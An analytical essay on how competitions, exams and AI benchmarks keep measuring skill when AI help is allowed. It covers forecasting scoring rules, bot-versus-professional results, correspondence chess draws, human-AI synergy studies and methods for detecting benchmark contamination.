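Forecasting tournaments rank people who work at home, unwatched, with whatever tools they like. Serrano's midterm and Anthropic's first take-home test failed under the same conditions. A tournament has one advantage over both because nobody has the answers when the entries come in. The scores therefore still measure how accurate the forecasts are, but they are much less useful to an organiser who wants to know how good the entrants are.

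### From question to payout

The blog Astral Codex Ten runs a yearly contest with Metaculus, a forecasting website. For the 2026 contest, readers suggested questions about US politics, AI, international affairs and culture. Entrants had until 17 January to submit their predictions, and Metaculus then took a snapshot of them. Entrants may keep changing their forecasts during the year, but only the snapshot counts towards the $10,000 in prizes (Astral Codex Ten, *ACX/Metaculus Prediction Contest 2026*, 2026).

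Under its default contest rules, Metaculus (2025) makes the final decision on what happened, drops questions that turn out to be ambiguous, and uses an algorithm to divide the prizes by accuracy.

The simplest common measure of accuracy is the Brier score, which Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, define for a yes-or-no question as:

Brier score = (*q* − *y*)²

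Here *q* is the probability the forecaster states, and *y* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25.

Suppose a forecaster believes that a bill has a 70% chance of passing, and wonders whether to say so or to exaggerate.

| Stated probability | Score if the bill passes | Score if it fails | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
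| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| 100% | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.30 |

Honesty gives the best expected score, and this holds for any belief. Someone who believes the probability is *p* but states *q* expects:

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

The last term doesn't depend on *q*, and the squared gap is zero when *q* equals *p*, so the forecaster minimizes the expected penalty by stating *p*. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property proper. Many reasonable-looking rules aren't proper. If the penalty were the distance between *q* and *y*, the forecaster in the example would expect a penalty of 0.7 − 0.4*q* and would do best to say 100%.

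The leftover term, *p*(1 − *p*), is the penalty for the event's unpredictability. It is 0.25 for a coin toss and 0.0475 for an event with a 5% chance, so people's Brier scores are comparable only if they answered the same questions or somebody adjusts for how unpredictable their questions were.

Prizes can undo the incentive to be honest. Suppose 20 questions all depend on who wins an election that looks like a coin toss. An honest forecaster answers 50% to each and scores 0.25. A gambler picks a winner and answers every question 0% or 100% accordingly, which gives a perfect score half the time and the worst possible score otherwise. The gambler's expected score is 0.5, twice as bad as the honest forecaster's, but the gambler has a 50% chance of coming first. Paleka and colleagues quote the winner of a 2022 contest, who chose answers to "maximize my probability of winning". They recommend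 judging forecasters over several separate periods, because a gambler is unlikely to be lucky in all of them. Organisers could also make prizes depend less on coming first.

### What the score measures when AI helps

A chatbot can't look up the result of a vote that hasn't happened. It can only give a probability, and if that is better than the entrant's own, using it improves the score because the forecast is better.

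The score is a reliable measure of accuracy only over many questions, though. On questions that are close to coin tosses, a forecaster who knows the true probabilities has an expected advantage of 0.01 per question over one who is always ten percentage points off, but chance moves the difference between their scores by about 0.1 on each question. The expected gap becomes as large as the margin of error only after nearly 400 independent questions, and most contests have far fewer.

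Some forecasting questions can never be answered. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) gives the example of how a Democratic win at the next election would affect the chances of a stock market crash. If the Democrats lose, nobody can score the forecast. If they win and a crash follows, that still doesn't show their victory caused it. The Forecasting Research Institute is studying such forecasts with Freeciv, a strategy game that researchers can replay from a saved position with one thing changed. The real election can't be replayed, so a buyer has to decide whether to trust an AI's forecast without a score.

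### Buying forecasts and finding forecasters

A grain trader who buys forecasts of next year's harvest can ignore AI help, but an organiser looking for talented forecasters can't. Metaculus is in the organiser's position because it says its contests are designed to evaluate "participants' forecasting and reasoning skills". By default, bots can't win prizes, but people may use AI as long as what they submit reflects "their own decisions and understanding". Metaculus' *Official Competition Rules for the Bridgewater Open Forecasting Tournament* (2025) repeat this clause. Nobody can tell from a number between 0 and 100 what the entrant understood, so this is a rule-only approach, much like the universities' amber category.

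Rules on bots differ between contests. Metaculus barred them from a 2025 policy contest it ran with RAND. It lets them win prizes in its $7,500 Market Pulse tournament, while in the more popular Metaculus Cup they may compete but can't win money (Metaculus, 2026).

Metaculus has to keep human help out of the tournaments it holds to test AI. Its 2024 rules, summed up as "No human in the loop", barred bot makers from previewing a bot's forecasts on open questions and then adjusting the bot. A bot maker could easily do this in secret, so Metaculus requires makers to let its staff inspect their code.

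A good rank in the Metaculus Cup is now weak evidence of a person's ability. Metaculus' *AI Forecasting in 2026* reports that a simple bot combining Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a news service would have ranked 33rd among 1,130 people in spring 2026. Anyone who had built the same bot and entered its forecasts by hand would have finished in the top 3%. Much of that high rank comes from answering many questions, since the bot also came 33rd among the 54 people who answered more than three quarters of them. Still, an employer who hired from the top 3% could end up with someone who had only copied a bot's forecasts.

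Specialised bots do better. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that AI agents held five of the top ten places in the summer Cup on 20 August, including first. De Neufville works with one of the companies that build such agents, but he describes the Cup standings as more like exhibition results than a strict head-to-head. He also says that top human forecasters already use AI to find information and supplement their analysis, so even the people who beat the bots may have had AI help.

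Supervising forecasters, as in an exam hall, would solve this, but a good forecast can take days of reading. The organiser could also give everyone the same AI forecast and measure what each person adds to it, though this has problems too.

### Bots against professionals

Two years ago it was still unclear whether AI helped forecasters. In a randomised trial in 2024, Schoenegger and colleagues had 991 people answer six forecasting questions. Some could consult assistants built on GPT-4, while a control group got a weaker model that gave no forecasts. People with the GPT-4 assistants were 24% to 28% more accurate than the control group. Even an assistant instructed to be overconfident and neglect base rates helped. But six questions are very few, and one of them had an unusually large influence on the results.

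Metaculus has since compared bots directly with people. In its spring 2026 tournament, 173 bots answered 297 questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Ten professional forecasters (Metaculus calls them Pros) answered 99 of the same questions, and Metaculus hid their forecasts from the bots. It then formed a team of the ten bots that had done best on the other questions, so a bot couldn't get onto the team through luck on the 99 shared ones. For yes-or-no questions, each team's forecast was the median of its members' forecasts.

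The scores below use Metaculus' own scoring rule, not the Brier score. Zero means the teams were equally accurate, and a negative number means the Pros did better. The figures for 2024 and 2025 are from Metaculus' report on the second quarter of 2025, and the latest are from Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*.

| Season | Bot team's score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
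| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1 (worked out from the p-value) |

The Pros have won every time, but their last two wins are well within the margin of error. The gap narrowed too much between mid-2025 and spring 2026 for chance to explain it, though easier questions could account for part of the change. The margin of error shrank from 8.6 points to 3.6 with about the same number of questions, so the teams must have differed much less on a typical question. Either better bots or easier questions would have that effect.

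Individual Pros still do well. Four of the ten beat every bot in the summer, down from nine in the spring. That ranking adds up points over all questions, so it also penalises bots that miss some. One bot had a higher average score than most of the Pros in the spring but came 15th because it had answered only 71 of the 99 questions.

### ForecastBench and the copied price

The other main comparison is ForecastBench, a benchmark that the Forecasting Research Institute keeps supplied with new questions about the future. Half are "dataset" questions, which software generates from sources such as share prices and conflict statistics. The rest are "market" questions from prediction markets and forecasting sites, where a crowd has already estimated the event's probability. The human baseline comes from superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments.

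In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters' median forecast. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, was also the first AI to rank above the superforecasters on market questions. The institute considers market questions a better test of human-like judgment than dataset questions, which reward looking up a lot of numbers.

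The superforecasters last made forecasts for the benchmark in 2024, so they and the AI systems answered different questions, and the institute compares them using a statistical adjustment. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that AI systems keep improving while the human score stays fixed. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the outcome, but the institute also warns that the comparison gets less reliable with time. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. The Metaculus results are better evidence of near-parity because both sides answered the same questions in the same season.

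ForecastBench also shows entrants the market's price from ten days before forecasts are due. *The Copier Line* (2026), by the pseudonymous analyst Dominus, calculates that simply submitting that price would score 70.9 on the benchmark's index, where always saying 50% scores 50. ForecastBench's own baseline models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, so the price accounted for nearly all of their improvement over always saying 50%, and they would have scored higher by copying it exactly. Cassi's system scored 76.6, and the superforecasters, who also saw the price, scored 75.6.

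Dominus reports that 442 of 527 entries did significantly worse than the market, and none did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests. This comparison is slightly harsh because it uses the market price on the day forecasts were due, which entrants had not been shown. They had seen an older price, and 204 of the 273 entries on the leaderboard did no better than an entry that copied it.

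Copying doesn't make a forecast less accurate. But a buyer who can see the market price for free gains nothing by paying for a copy of it, and an evaluator may credit a model with judgment that belongs to the crowd. *Announcing the AI Forecasting Benchmark Series* explains that Metaculus didn't display the crowd's forecast on open questions when it started its bot contests. Bots could still use public forecasts on other platforms, which an organiser can't hide. Paleka and colleagues instead propose giving everyone the crowd's forecast and scoring only the improvement on it. This works even if every entrant copies, because a copied forecast scores zero.

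### When everyone asks the same model

Tournaments often average many people's forecasts, because individual errors partly cancel out. If the errors have variance *σ*² and the correlation between any two people's errors is *ρ*, the error of the average of *n* forecasts has a variance of:

*σ*² × (*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)/*n*)

If 100 forecasters make unrelated errors, the error variance of their average forecast is 1% of that of a single forecast. If they all consult the same model and the correlation between their errors rises to 0.5, the figure is 50.5%, so averaging all 100 forecasts is about as accurate as averaging two independent ones. Each entrant's score may have improved at the same time, which makes the loss hard to notice.

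It is unclear how far this has happened. Schoenegger and colleagues looked for a loss of diversity among people with AI assistants and found no consistent sign of one. Among the spring bots, the best bot alone scored −4.51 against the Pro team, and teams of two to ten scored around −2, so averaging helped a little and then stopped helping. Very large teams did worse, and all 274 summer bots together scored −12.08, but weak bots would make an average less accurate even if their errors were unrelated.

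Forecasters do share some blind spots. Alexander writes that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. Earlier this summer, they gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a famous set of mathematical questions, in 2026. AI has now solved one, so that forecast gets a Brier score of 0.90. Averaging in more forecasters who also believed 5% would not have improved the score.

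An organiser can count near-identical forecasts as one when averaging, or pay for accuracy relative to the other entrants, so that repeating the common answer earns little. Some bot makers already look for models that forecast differently. The best open-source bot in the spring combined several models, and its maker included Grok because Grok's forecasts correlate less with the others'.

### Answers that arrive early

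A forecasting question can tolerate AI help only while its answer is unknown, and sometimes the answer is available before the question closes. De Neufville describes an AI agent that, for a recent Metaculus Cup question, read election results in Amharic from the Ethiopian election board's files. If those files already settled the question, the agent was looking up an answer that few human entrants could have read, which is useful to someone buying forecasts but isn't evidence of foresight.

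If a tournament closes its questions before any part of the answer can come out, no entrant can gain an advantage by finding it first. The Astral Codex Ten contest accepted no forecasts after 17 January. Metaculus' first bot contests kept each question open for 24 hours and scored only the forecast that stood at the end, so all the bots had nearly the same information. The RAND contest instead averaged each entrant's score over time and encouraged updates. This suits an organiser who wants a current forecast every day, but it also rewards whoever notices the news first, which favours entrants who use software to monitor it overnight.

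Entrants may also be able to bring about the outcome they predicted. Paleka and colleagues mention that Manifold, a prediction market, has many personal questions such as "Will I go to the gym today?", where the person asking can decide the answer. Few questions are so easy to manipulate, but if a contest asks whether a little-known video will reach 10,000 views by Friday, an entrant could buy the views, and AI agents may make such manipulation cheaper. A proper scoring rule doesn't prevent this because it assumes that the forecaster can't affect the event. Organisers have to choose outcomes too big for any entrant to influence, keep prizes smaller than the cost of influencing them, and exclude insiders. Metaculus excludes its own employees and their close family, which matters because the site also decides how each question resolves.

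### Why past events don't work as well

A developer who wants to compare two versions of a model this week can't wait until next summer for outcomes, so researchers often use backtesting, in which they ask models about past events as if it were still an earlier date. Because the answers already exist, they can leak into the test, and Paleka and colleagues show many ways this can happen.

The choice of questions can give away the answers. In 2021, someone could reasonably have asked whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. A forecaster who gets that question in 2025, and knows that the tester has the answer, can deduce that it is no, because she would not have turned 100 until 2026. At least 3.8% of the questions in one earlier dataset and 10% in another gave away their answers in a similar way. Questions written afterwards from news reports are worse. One asked whether a body would be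 found in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024, which nobody would think to ask unless it had happened. Even weak classifiers correctly answered more than 80% of the yes-or-no questions in that dataset.

Search engines also leak information about later events. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with results restricted to before December 2018, the city's virology institute featured prominently, although it became world-famous only with the pandemic. Today's search engine ranks old pages using later information about which ones turned out to matter. A tester can avoid this by searching a stored collection of old pages with a simple method that uses no later data, but the results will be worse.

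The model's own memory is the hardest to control. Developers publish a cutoff date for each model's training data, but mainly to warn users that the model may be out of date. GPT-4o, which had a stated cutoff of October 2023, answered that it had no information about a meeting between Biden and Xi that year. When the researchers told it that its cutoff was November, it gave the correct date, 15 November. This may have been a guess, since newspapers were already discussing a visit in October. Paleka and colleagues advise leaving a gap of a few months after the stated cutoff, or using only events after the model's release.

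Testers usually check for leaked answers by comparing a model's scores on events before and after its training cutoff. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, show that this check doesn't work. They scored five leading models only on ForecastBench questions that resolved at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, so none of the outcomes could have been in the training data. Four of the five still did significantly better on the older questions, by up to 0.061 on the Brier scale. Training data is legitimately more useful for predicting the months just after the cutoff than later ones, and this produces the same pattern in the scores as memorised answers.

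They also prove that more questions wouldn't help. Suppose a model has an average Brier score of 0.10 on events before its cutoff. Based on forecasts and outcomes alone, the score it would get without already knowing the outcomes could be anything from 0.10 to 1. The top of that range is unrealistic, because always saying 50% scores 0.25. But even a range from 0.10 to 0.25 covers everything from an excellent forecaster to a useless one.

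Even a vague trace of an event's outcome in a model's training data can seriously distort its score. Suppose the model would otherwise have given a 40% chance to an event that happened, and the trace moves its forecast halfway to the truth, to 70%. The Brier score falls from 0.36 to 0.09, which removes three quarters of the error. In general, moving the forecast a fraction *w* of the way to the truth removes a share *w*(2 − *w*) of the error, which is already 51% when *w* is 0.3. The distortion is largest for surprising events that the press covered heavily, so an average contamination rate can be misleading.

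Measuring leakage requires either a known cutoff date or a second model for comparison. If the cutoff date is known, the tester can look for a sudden jump in errors there, because ordinary knowledge should fade gradually while memorised outcomes stop at the cutoff. This reveals only leakage close to that date. The tester can instead compare the model with one that can't have seen the outcomes but whose knowledge goes stale in the same way, though such a model may be hard to find. Zhang and Stadie tried both methods on models in which they had planted leaked answers. The methods detected the leaks and found none in a matching model without them. Among leading models, they found a sign of leakage at the cutoff in one. In five others that had looked suspicious on the usual check, they found no significant leakage at the dates they tested, though they could have missed a small leak.

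## Does allowing AI to everyone solve the problem?

If everyone may use AI, using it isn't cheating, so nobody has to police it. Forecasting tournaments can allow AI because the people who buy forecasts mostly want accuracy. But an employer or university that allows AI still has to distinguish between people of different ability, which gets harder as the score AI can achieve on its own rises.

### What is left to measure

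Suppose an AI answers a share *a* of a test's questions correctly, and candidates may change its answers before handing them in. Let *d* be the share of the AI's mistakes that a candidate corrects, and *f* the share of its correct answers that the candidate spoils. The expected score is:

score = *a*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *a*)*d*

A candidate who submits the AI's answers unchanged scores *a*, the fraction the AI gets right. Changing answers raises the score only if *d*/*f*, the candidate's chance of correcting a wrong answer divided by their chance of spoiling a right one, is greater than *a*/(1 − *a*). The ratio must exceed 4 if the AI gets 80% right, and 19 if it gets 95% right. Candidates below the threshold do best by submitting the AI's answers unchanged, so they all get the same score.

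Luck also matters more as the AI improves. Suppose two candidates never change a correct AI answer to a wrong one. The better candidate has a 60% chance of correcting each AI mistake, and the weaker one has a 30% chance.

| AI mistakes in the test | Better candidate scores higher | Tie | Weaker candidate scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 96% | 2% | 2% |
| 5 | 75% | 15% | 9% |
| 1 | 42% | 46% | 12% |

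A longer test would help, but if the AI gets 99% right, it takes 2,000 questions to collect 20 mistakes.

On open-ended tasks, candidates can also raise their scores by paying for more AI attempts. Suppose an AI's scores on a programming task follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 4 points, and candidates can see the score of each attempt. The best of 10 attempts is on average about 6 points above the AI's mean, and the best of 100 is about 10 points above it. A candidate with the time and money for 100 attempts therefore scores on average about 4 points higher than one who can make only 10, even if neither understands the program.

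### What happened to correspondence chess

Correspondence chess players send each other moves by post or through a website, typically with 50 days for every ten moves. Nobody can see whether they consult an engine, a program that finds strong moves. Chess.com bans engines from its slow games and uses software to check the winners' moves. The International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF), which runs the world championship, requires every rated event to allow engines (ICCF, 2026).

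The table shows how often games in the championship finals ended in a draw. The figures for the first 32 finals come from the Correspondence Chess League of America (CCLA). Those for the last two come from Tani (2025), *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*, and the next year's report, Tani (2026).

| Finals | Began | Games | Draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–15 | 1950–1996 | 1,621 | 39% |
| 16–25 | 1999–2009 | 1,193 | 64% |
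| 26–32 | 2010–2020 | 952 | 88% |
| 33 | 2022 | 136 | 93% |
| 34 (54% finished by August 2026) | 2024 | about 57 | 100% |

Grandmasters who meet in person, without engines, also draw often. ChessBase (2017), a chess software company, collected games since 1971 between players both rated above 2600, and about 53% were draws. Draws are more common in world championship matches. According to The Spectator's *Lengthy Correspondence* (2022), more than 75% of the slow games in Magnus Carlsen's five title matches were draws. The score in ChessBase's *World Championship Game 10* (2026) implies that eight of the first ten games in the 2026 match were draws.

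Some of the rise in correspondence chess draws might therefore have happened without engines, because chess players make fewer mistakes than they used to. But a title match is between two players of nearly equal strength, while a correspondence final has 15 or 17 entrants, and the stronger ones should sometimes beat the weaker ones. In the last two finals, nobody won a game by playing better than the opponent.

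The 33rd final did have ten wins, all because Aleksandr Dronov, a former champion, died while it was under way. The ten opponents with unfinished games against him received wins. Every other game in the final was drawn, so those ten shared the title, ahead of the six players who had already drawn with Dronov. The ICCF has since changed its rules so that adjudicators normally decide such unfinished games.

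Jon Edwards won the 32nd final with two wins and 14 draws. Edwards (2023) admits in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* that one of the wins came from a clerical error. One player lost 13 of 16 games, and 116 of the 120 games between the other players were draws.

Edwards nevertheless denies that the title simply went to the player with the best computer. In *USA's Jon Edwards Wins the ICCF World Championship* (2023), he concedes that he owns very powerful machines but says that the new ideas and long-term plans in his games were human, with computers checking them. Some of his earlier games support this. In one, the engines of the time recommended a line that left White a pawn ahead in an unwinnable endgame. Edwards found a different rook move, which led to a winning endgame that the engines had not predicted.

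Newer engines, based on neural networks, left far fewer opportunities for this. In the 32nd final, Edwards planned to make Sergey Osipov advance one pawn by three squares. The first square took 37 moves of manoeuvring. Forcing the second would have taken more than 50 moves without a capture or pawn move, which is long enough for the opponent to claim a draw. Edwards tried another plan, but the game still ended in a draw.

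People may still be adding something despite all these draws. Chess is probably a draw if both sides play perfectly, so a player who improves on an engine's moves may still get only half a point.

### Scoring the draws

One remedy is to score draws more finely. In an open letter, *Correspondence Chess* (2015), the correspondence grandmaster Arno Nickel reported that 82.3% of 1,512 top-level games were drawn and warned that draws were eroding the idea of competition. His *Not all draws are the same* (2025) put the share at around 98% in many tournaments and announced a trial of a scoring system by Venceslav Rutar, a retired physicist. A win counts 5–0 and an equal draw 2–2, but a draw counts 3–1 for a player who has more material left at the end.

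This could reveal differences that the usual score hides. A reader objected that extra material isn't always an advantage and that players might become more cautious. Nickel acknowledged in 2015 that programmers could also adjust engines to a new scoring system, after which everyone would again have much the same help.

The ICCF also lets organisers break ties by how well players predict their opponents' moves. With each move, a player submits a guess at the reply and gets a point if it is right. If both players in a game predict equally well, Black wins the comparison. This usually produces a winner, but it changes what the tournament measures. If most players follow the same engine, someone who has that engine can predict their moves without being any better at chess.

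Players still enjoy the game. Entries for the championship's preliminary round rose from 180 to 221 in 2026, although Tani could find only 15 qualified players for the 34th final instead of the usual 17. But an employer with one vacancy has to choose somebody, whereas a hobby can survive without a clear winner.

### When amateurs beat grandmasters

In the 2000s, chess tournaments that allowed computer help could still measure differences in skill. Between 2005 and 2008, players in a series of eight "freestyle" tournaments could consult any computers they liked during games lasting a few hours. Two American amateurs rated 1685 and 1398, far below master level, won the first one. According to ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005), they used three computers and beat teams of strong grandmasters. Luck can strongly affect a single tournament, but the result suggests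 that using engines well was a different skill from playing chess well.

*Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* used a later engine, Stockfish 4, to compare the moves in 850 performances from these tournaments with those in about as many performances by computers playing alone in the same years. Freestyle teams produced 85 of the 100 performances that agreed most often with Stockfish's choices, but they did slightly worse than the computers on two measures of average error size. This is mixed evidence that adding people helped, and the study did not examine games between the two groups.

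The series ended in 2008, so the best available guide to what happened to any advantage is the later history of correspondence chess. About 60% of games were draws in the two finals that began in 2007, and 93% were draws in the one that began in 2017. People could add something while engines had weaknesses a careful person could recognise, such as poor long-term planning. Most of the chances to win disappeared along with those weaknesses.

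### Is working with AI a skill of its own?

An employer whose staff use AI all day may want to measure how well people work with it. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024) analysed 106 experiments. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. In many of these experiments, it would have been best to give the AI the whole task or not use it at all.

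Averages like these don't show whether some people are consistently better at working with AI. Christoph Riedl and Ben Weidmann tried to measure this in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2025), with data from 667 people. They used item response theory, a family of statistical models that separates people's ability from the difficulty of the questions. In its simplest form, the probability that a person answers correctly is:

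P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*θ* − *b*))

Here *θ* is the person's ability and *b* is the question's difficulty. If they are equal, the probability is 50%. Riedl and Weidmann also estimated the AI's ability and each person's separate ability to work with the AI, *κ*.

If *κ* and *θ* were the same ability, a model with one ability per person would predict the answers as well as a model with two. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) reports that the two-ability model predicted better by 50.9 units of log predictive density, with a standard error of 10.2. This is strong evidence that the two abilities differ, though they may still be correlated, so an exam without AI and a test of joint work can't fully replace each other.

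People who benefited most from AI on questions it could solve alone also tended to benefit most on questions it couldn't, with a correlation of 0.80 (95% interval 0.53 to 0.96). This suggests that being good with AI takes more than knowing when to let it answer, which should help only on questions the AI can solve.

Theory of mind, the ability to work out what others know and think, predicted how well people did with the AI but not how well they did alone. For someone who scored zero on this ability, the estimated benefit of AI was −0.07. The best guess is therefore no benefit, but the interval, from −0.84 to 0.70, includes both sizeable harm and sizeable benefit. These results don't show whether *κ* stays the same when a new model comes out, which an employer would need to know before using it to hire.

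The skill seems to depend partly on knowing where a particular AI goes wrong. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) describes a mathematical result that a human and an AI generally can't outperform the better of the two if they combine their answers using only each side's overall accuracy. To do better, they need to know who is more likely to be right on each question. The ratio *d*/*f* measures this.

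People learn when to rely on an AI by finding out which of its answers were wrong. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analysed earlier experiments and found tentative signs that people and AI did better together when people learned the outcomes. When the AI explained its answers, the pair tended to outperform both the person alone and the AI alone if people also got this feedback, and to do worse than the better of the two if they didn't. The experiments differed in other ways too, so feedback may not be the cause. But a candidate who has used a model for months may outperform an equally able one who first uses it in the test, so practice time beforehand would make the comparison fairer.

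Examiners might be tempted to measure a person's skill with AI by subtracting their score without it from their score with it. The result is much noisier than either score. If both tests have reliability *r*, the same spread of scores and a correlation of *c*, the reliability of the difference is:

(*r* − *c*) / (1 − *c*)

If scores with and without AI each have a reliability of 0.8 and correlate at 0.6, the difference between them has a reliability of only 0.5. Using the difference also penalises people who do well without AI, because they have less to gain. Reporting the two scores separately is usually better.

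### Interviews with an AI assistant

Some technology companies now expect candidates to use AI in coding interviews. Canva, an Australian design software company, announced in 2025 that it would ask engineering candidates to use AI tools and replace its interview on computer science fundamentals with one on AI-assisted coding. The problems are deliberately vague and too complex to solve with a single prompt. Interviewers look at how candidates break the problem down, when they rely on the AI and whether they notice and fix faults in its code. Meta began trying AI-assisted interviews the same year, partly because they resemble the work its engineers do.

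In these interviews, unlike in Anthropic's take-home test, someone watches the candidate work. Two candidates may submit equally good programs, but one asks why the AI chose a certain database and tests what happens when the database fails, while the other accepts the first version that runs. The interviewer can see this difference even if the finished programs would get the same score. The company can also give everyone the same model and the same amount of time, so nobody gains from a more expensive subscription.

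The drawback is that the result depends on the interviewer's judgment. Some interviewers may reward candidates who talk confidently about the AI's code, or mark down those who rightly accept it without much discussion. The announcements described what interviewers should look for but gave no figures on whether those criteria predict job performance. A company could check by having two interviewers score the same recordings independently, then comparing the scores with how well the people it hired are working a year later. It would learn more if it also hired some candidates with middling scores, since high scorers' scores may vary too little to show a relationship.

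### Coursework that assumes AI

University teachers who permit AI can also mark how students worked. For a report on local air pollution, students might submit a log of the main decisions they made, the AI suggestions they rejected and how they checked the rest. But an AI can also write a convincing log, so if students write it at home, the teacher can't tell whether they did the work themselves, just as with the report. The teacher learns more by watching students revise the report in class with an AI the university provides.

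Ansari's task of finding errors in an AI-written text is easier to mark if the teacher plants a known number of errors, such as ten. Students can also lose marks for each correct statement they wrongly change. Before using the task, the teacher should ask several current models to find the errors. If they find nine, only one is left to distinguish between students, as in the bottom row of the table above.

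A good mark on a task that allows AI doesn't show that the student could do the work without it. A university that wants graduates to be able to work both with and without AI has to test both, which is why the two-lane model includes secure assessments as well as open ones.

### Checking whether permission works

An examiner can estimate in advance whether permission will leave anything to measure. The examiner runs the AI on the task many times without human help and records the standard deviation of its scores, *s*_AI. A trial group of people then does the task with the same AI, and their scores have a standard deviation of *s*_people. If the AI's luck affects both groups equally, the reliability of people's scores can be at most about:

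1 − *s*_AI² / *s*_people²

If the AI's scores have a standard deviation of 4 and people's scores have a standard deviation of 10, the limit is 0.84. If people's scores have a standard deviation of only 5, the limit is 0.36, and most of the differences between candidates come from luck. The trial also has to include people whose skill the examiner already knows from their work, because differences in practice or spending could also produce a wide spread of scores.

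Allowing everyone to use AI keeps a test informative as long as people can still improve on the AI's work in ways that the score or an observer can detect, and everyone has the same model and enough time to use it. The test stops being informative once candidates can do about as well by submitting the AI's work unchanged. In 2005, freestyle chess players could still improve on the computer's moves. Players in the correspondence championship can now do about as well by playing those moves unchanged, though the rules on who may use a computer have stayed the same.

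## Can contamination of an AI benchmark be detected?

Testers sometimes find conclusive evidence of contamination, such as a model writing out test questions that nobody gave it, but it is much harder to show that a model has not seen a test. They can't allow contamination, as an employer might allow AI, because the score of a model that already has the answers doesn't show how it would do without them.

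### Two ways in

Test items can get into a model's training data, often because people have copied published questions to forums, study websites and code repositories. They may also be paraphrased or translated. A developer may also train a new model on worked solutions written by a stronger one. If the stronger model had memorised the test, the new one can learn the answers even though its developer never used the test file.

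*Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, a study from November 2026, distinguishes contamination from "benchmaxxing", in which developers train a model on questions very similar to a benchmark's without using the benchmark itself. Both raise a model's score more than its ability, but benchmaxxing leaves no copied questions to find.

Contamination can also happen during the test, even if the model's training data was clean. A model that can search the web may find the question with its answer, and a model that can read files may find a solution left in one. This is easier to investigate than contamination from training, because the tester can log every page and file the model opens, while few outsiders can see what a model was trained on.

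### Searching for copies

Anyone with a model's training data can search it for the benchmark's questions. The usual method is to split each question into overlapping runs of, say, eight words and count how many of those runs occur in the data. Outsiders usually don't have the data, so they have to search the public web instead and assume that developers collected what they find there.

*An Open Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* (2023) used a search engine and Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and found that between 1% and 47% of the items in six multiple-choice benchmarks were contaminated. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) checked 513 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, and flagged 13.8% of them. It flagged a question if more than 30% of its eight-word sequences appeared in the top search results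 along with the correct answer.

A web search can show that a question is available online, but not whether a particular model trained on it. It also misses paraphrases. In one problem from GSM8K, the school maths benchmark, James writes a 3-page letter to 2 different friends twice a week, and the task is to work out how many pages he writes a year. Suppose a website has a version in which Anna posts three pages to each of two friends every Monday and Thursday, and the task is to find how many pages she sends in a year. The answer is still 624, but the two versions share no run of eight words.

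Finding a copy also doesn't show how much it helped. In the 2023 report, models did significantly better on contaminated items in two benchmarks, while contamination in MMLU made little difference. The 2026 study estimates that contamination adds about 5.4 percentage points to scores in science and technology subjects, but it calculates this by multiplying the models' accuracy by the contamination rate and a fixed, assumed factor of 0.4, rather than by measuring the effect.

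Testers can also check for contamination using canary strings, the markers in benchmark files. They give the model the beginning of the string and ask for the rest, which they can do in an ordinary conversation. If the model correctly supplies 16 random hexadecimal characters, it has almost certainly seen the string, because the chance of guessing them is about 1 in 18 quintillion. But it may have seen the string on a web page that discusses it rather than in the benchmark files. A model that can't complete the string may still have trained on a copy of the questions with the marker removed.

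### Getting the model to recite the test

A tester can also show a model half of a test question and ask for the other half. This too works through an ordinary conversation, but the half shown may make the rest easy to guess.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) avoids that problem. It used base models, which developers have trained to continue text but haven't yet turned into chatbots. The study gave each model a few solved examples and one test question, then let it keep writing after it answered. Some models produced other questions from the same test. The study counted a question as leaked only if the question, any answer options and the reference answer all matched the original, ignoring capitalization and spacing, and none of that text had been in the input. One model reproduced a programming problem, including its misspelling "examble".

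| | ERNIE-5.5-Flash | MiMo-V2.5 | Hy3-preview | DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming) | 96.3% | 73.8% | 6.7% | 9.1% |
| OpenBookQA (school science) | 85.4% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 80.1% | 4.4% | 5.1% | 0.8% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 34.6% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| HumanEval+ (programming) | 6.1% | 7.9% | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| Average score on 20 benchmarks | 85.2 | 80.0 | 79.9 | 78.0 |
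| Same, with leaked items marked wrong | 68.6 | 75.0 | 78.6 | 76.5 |

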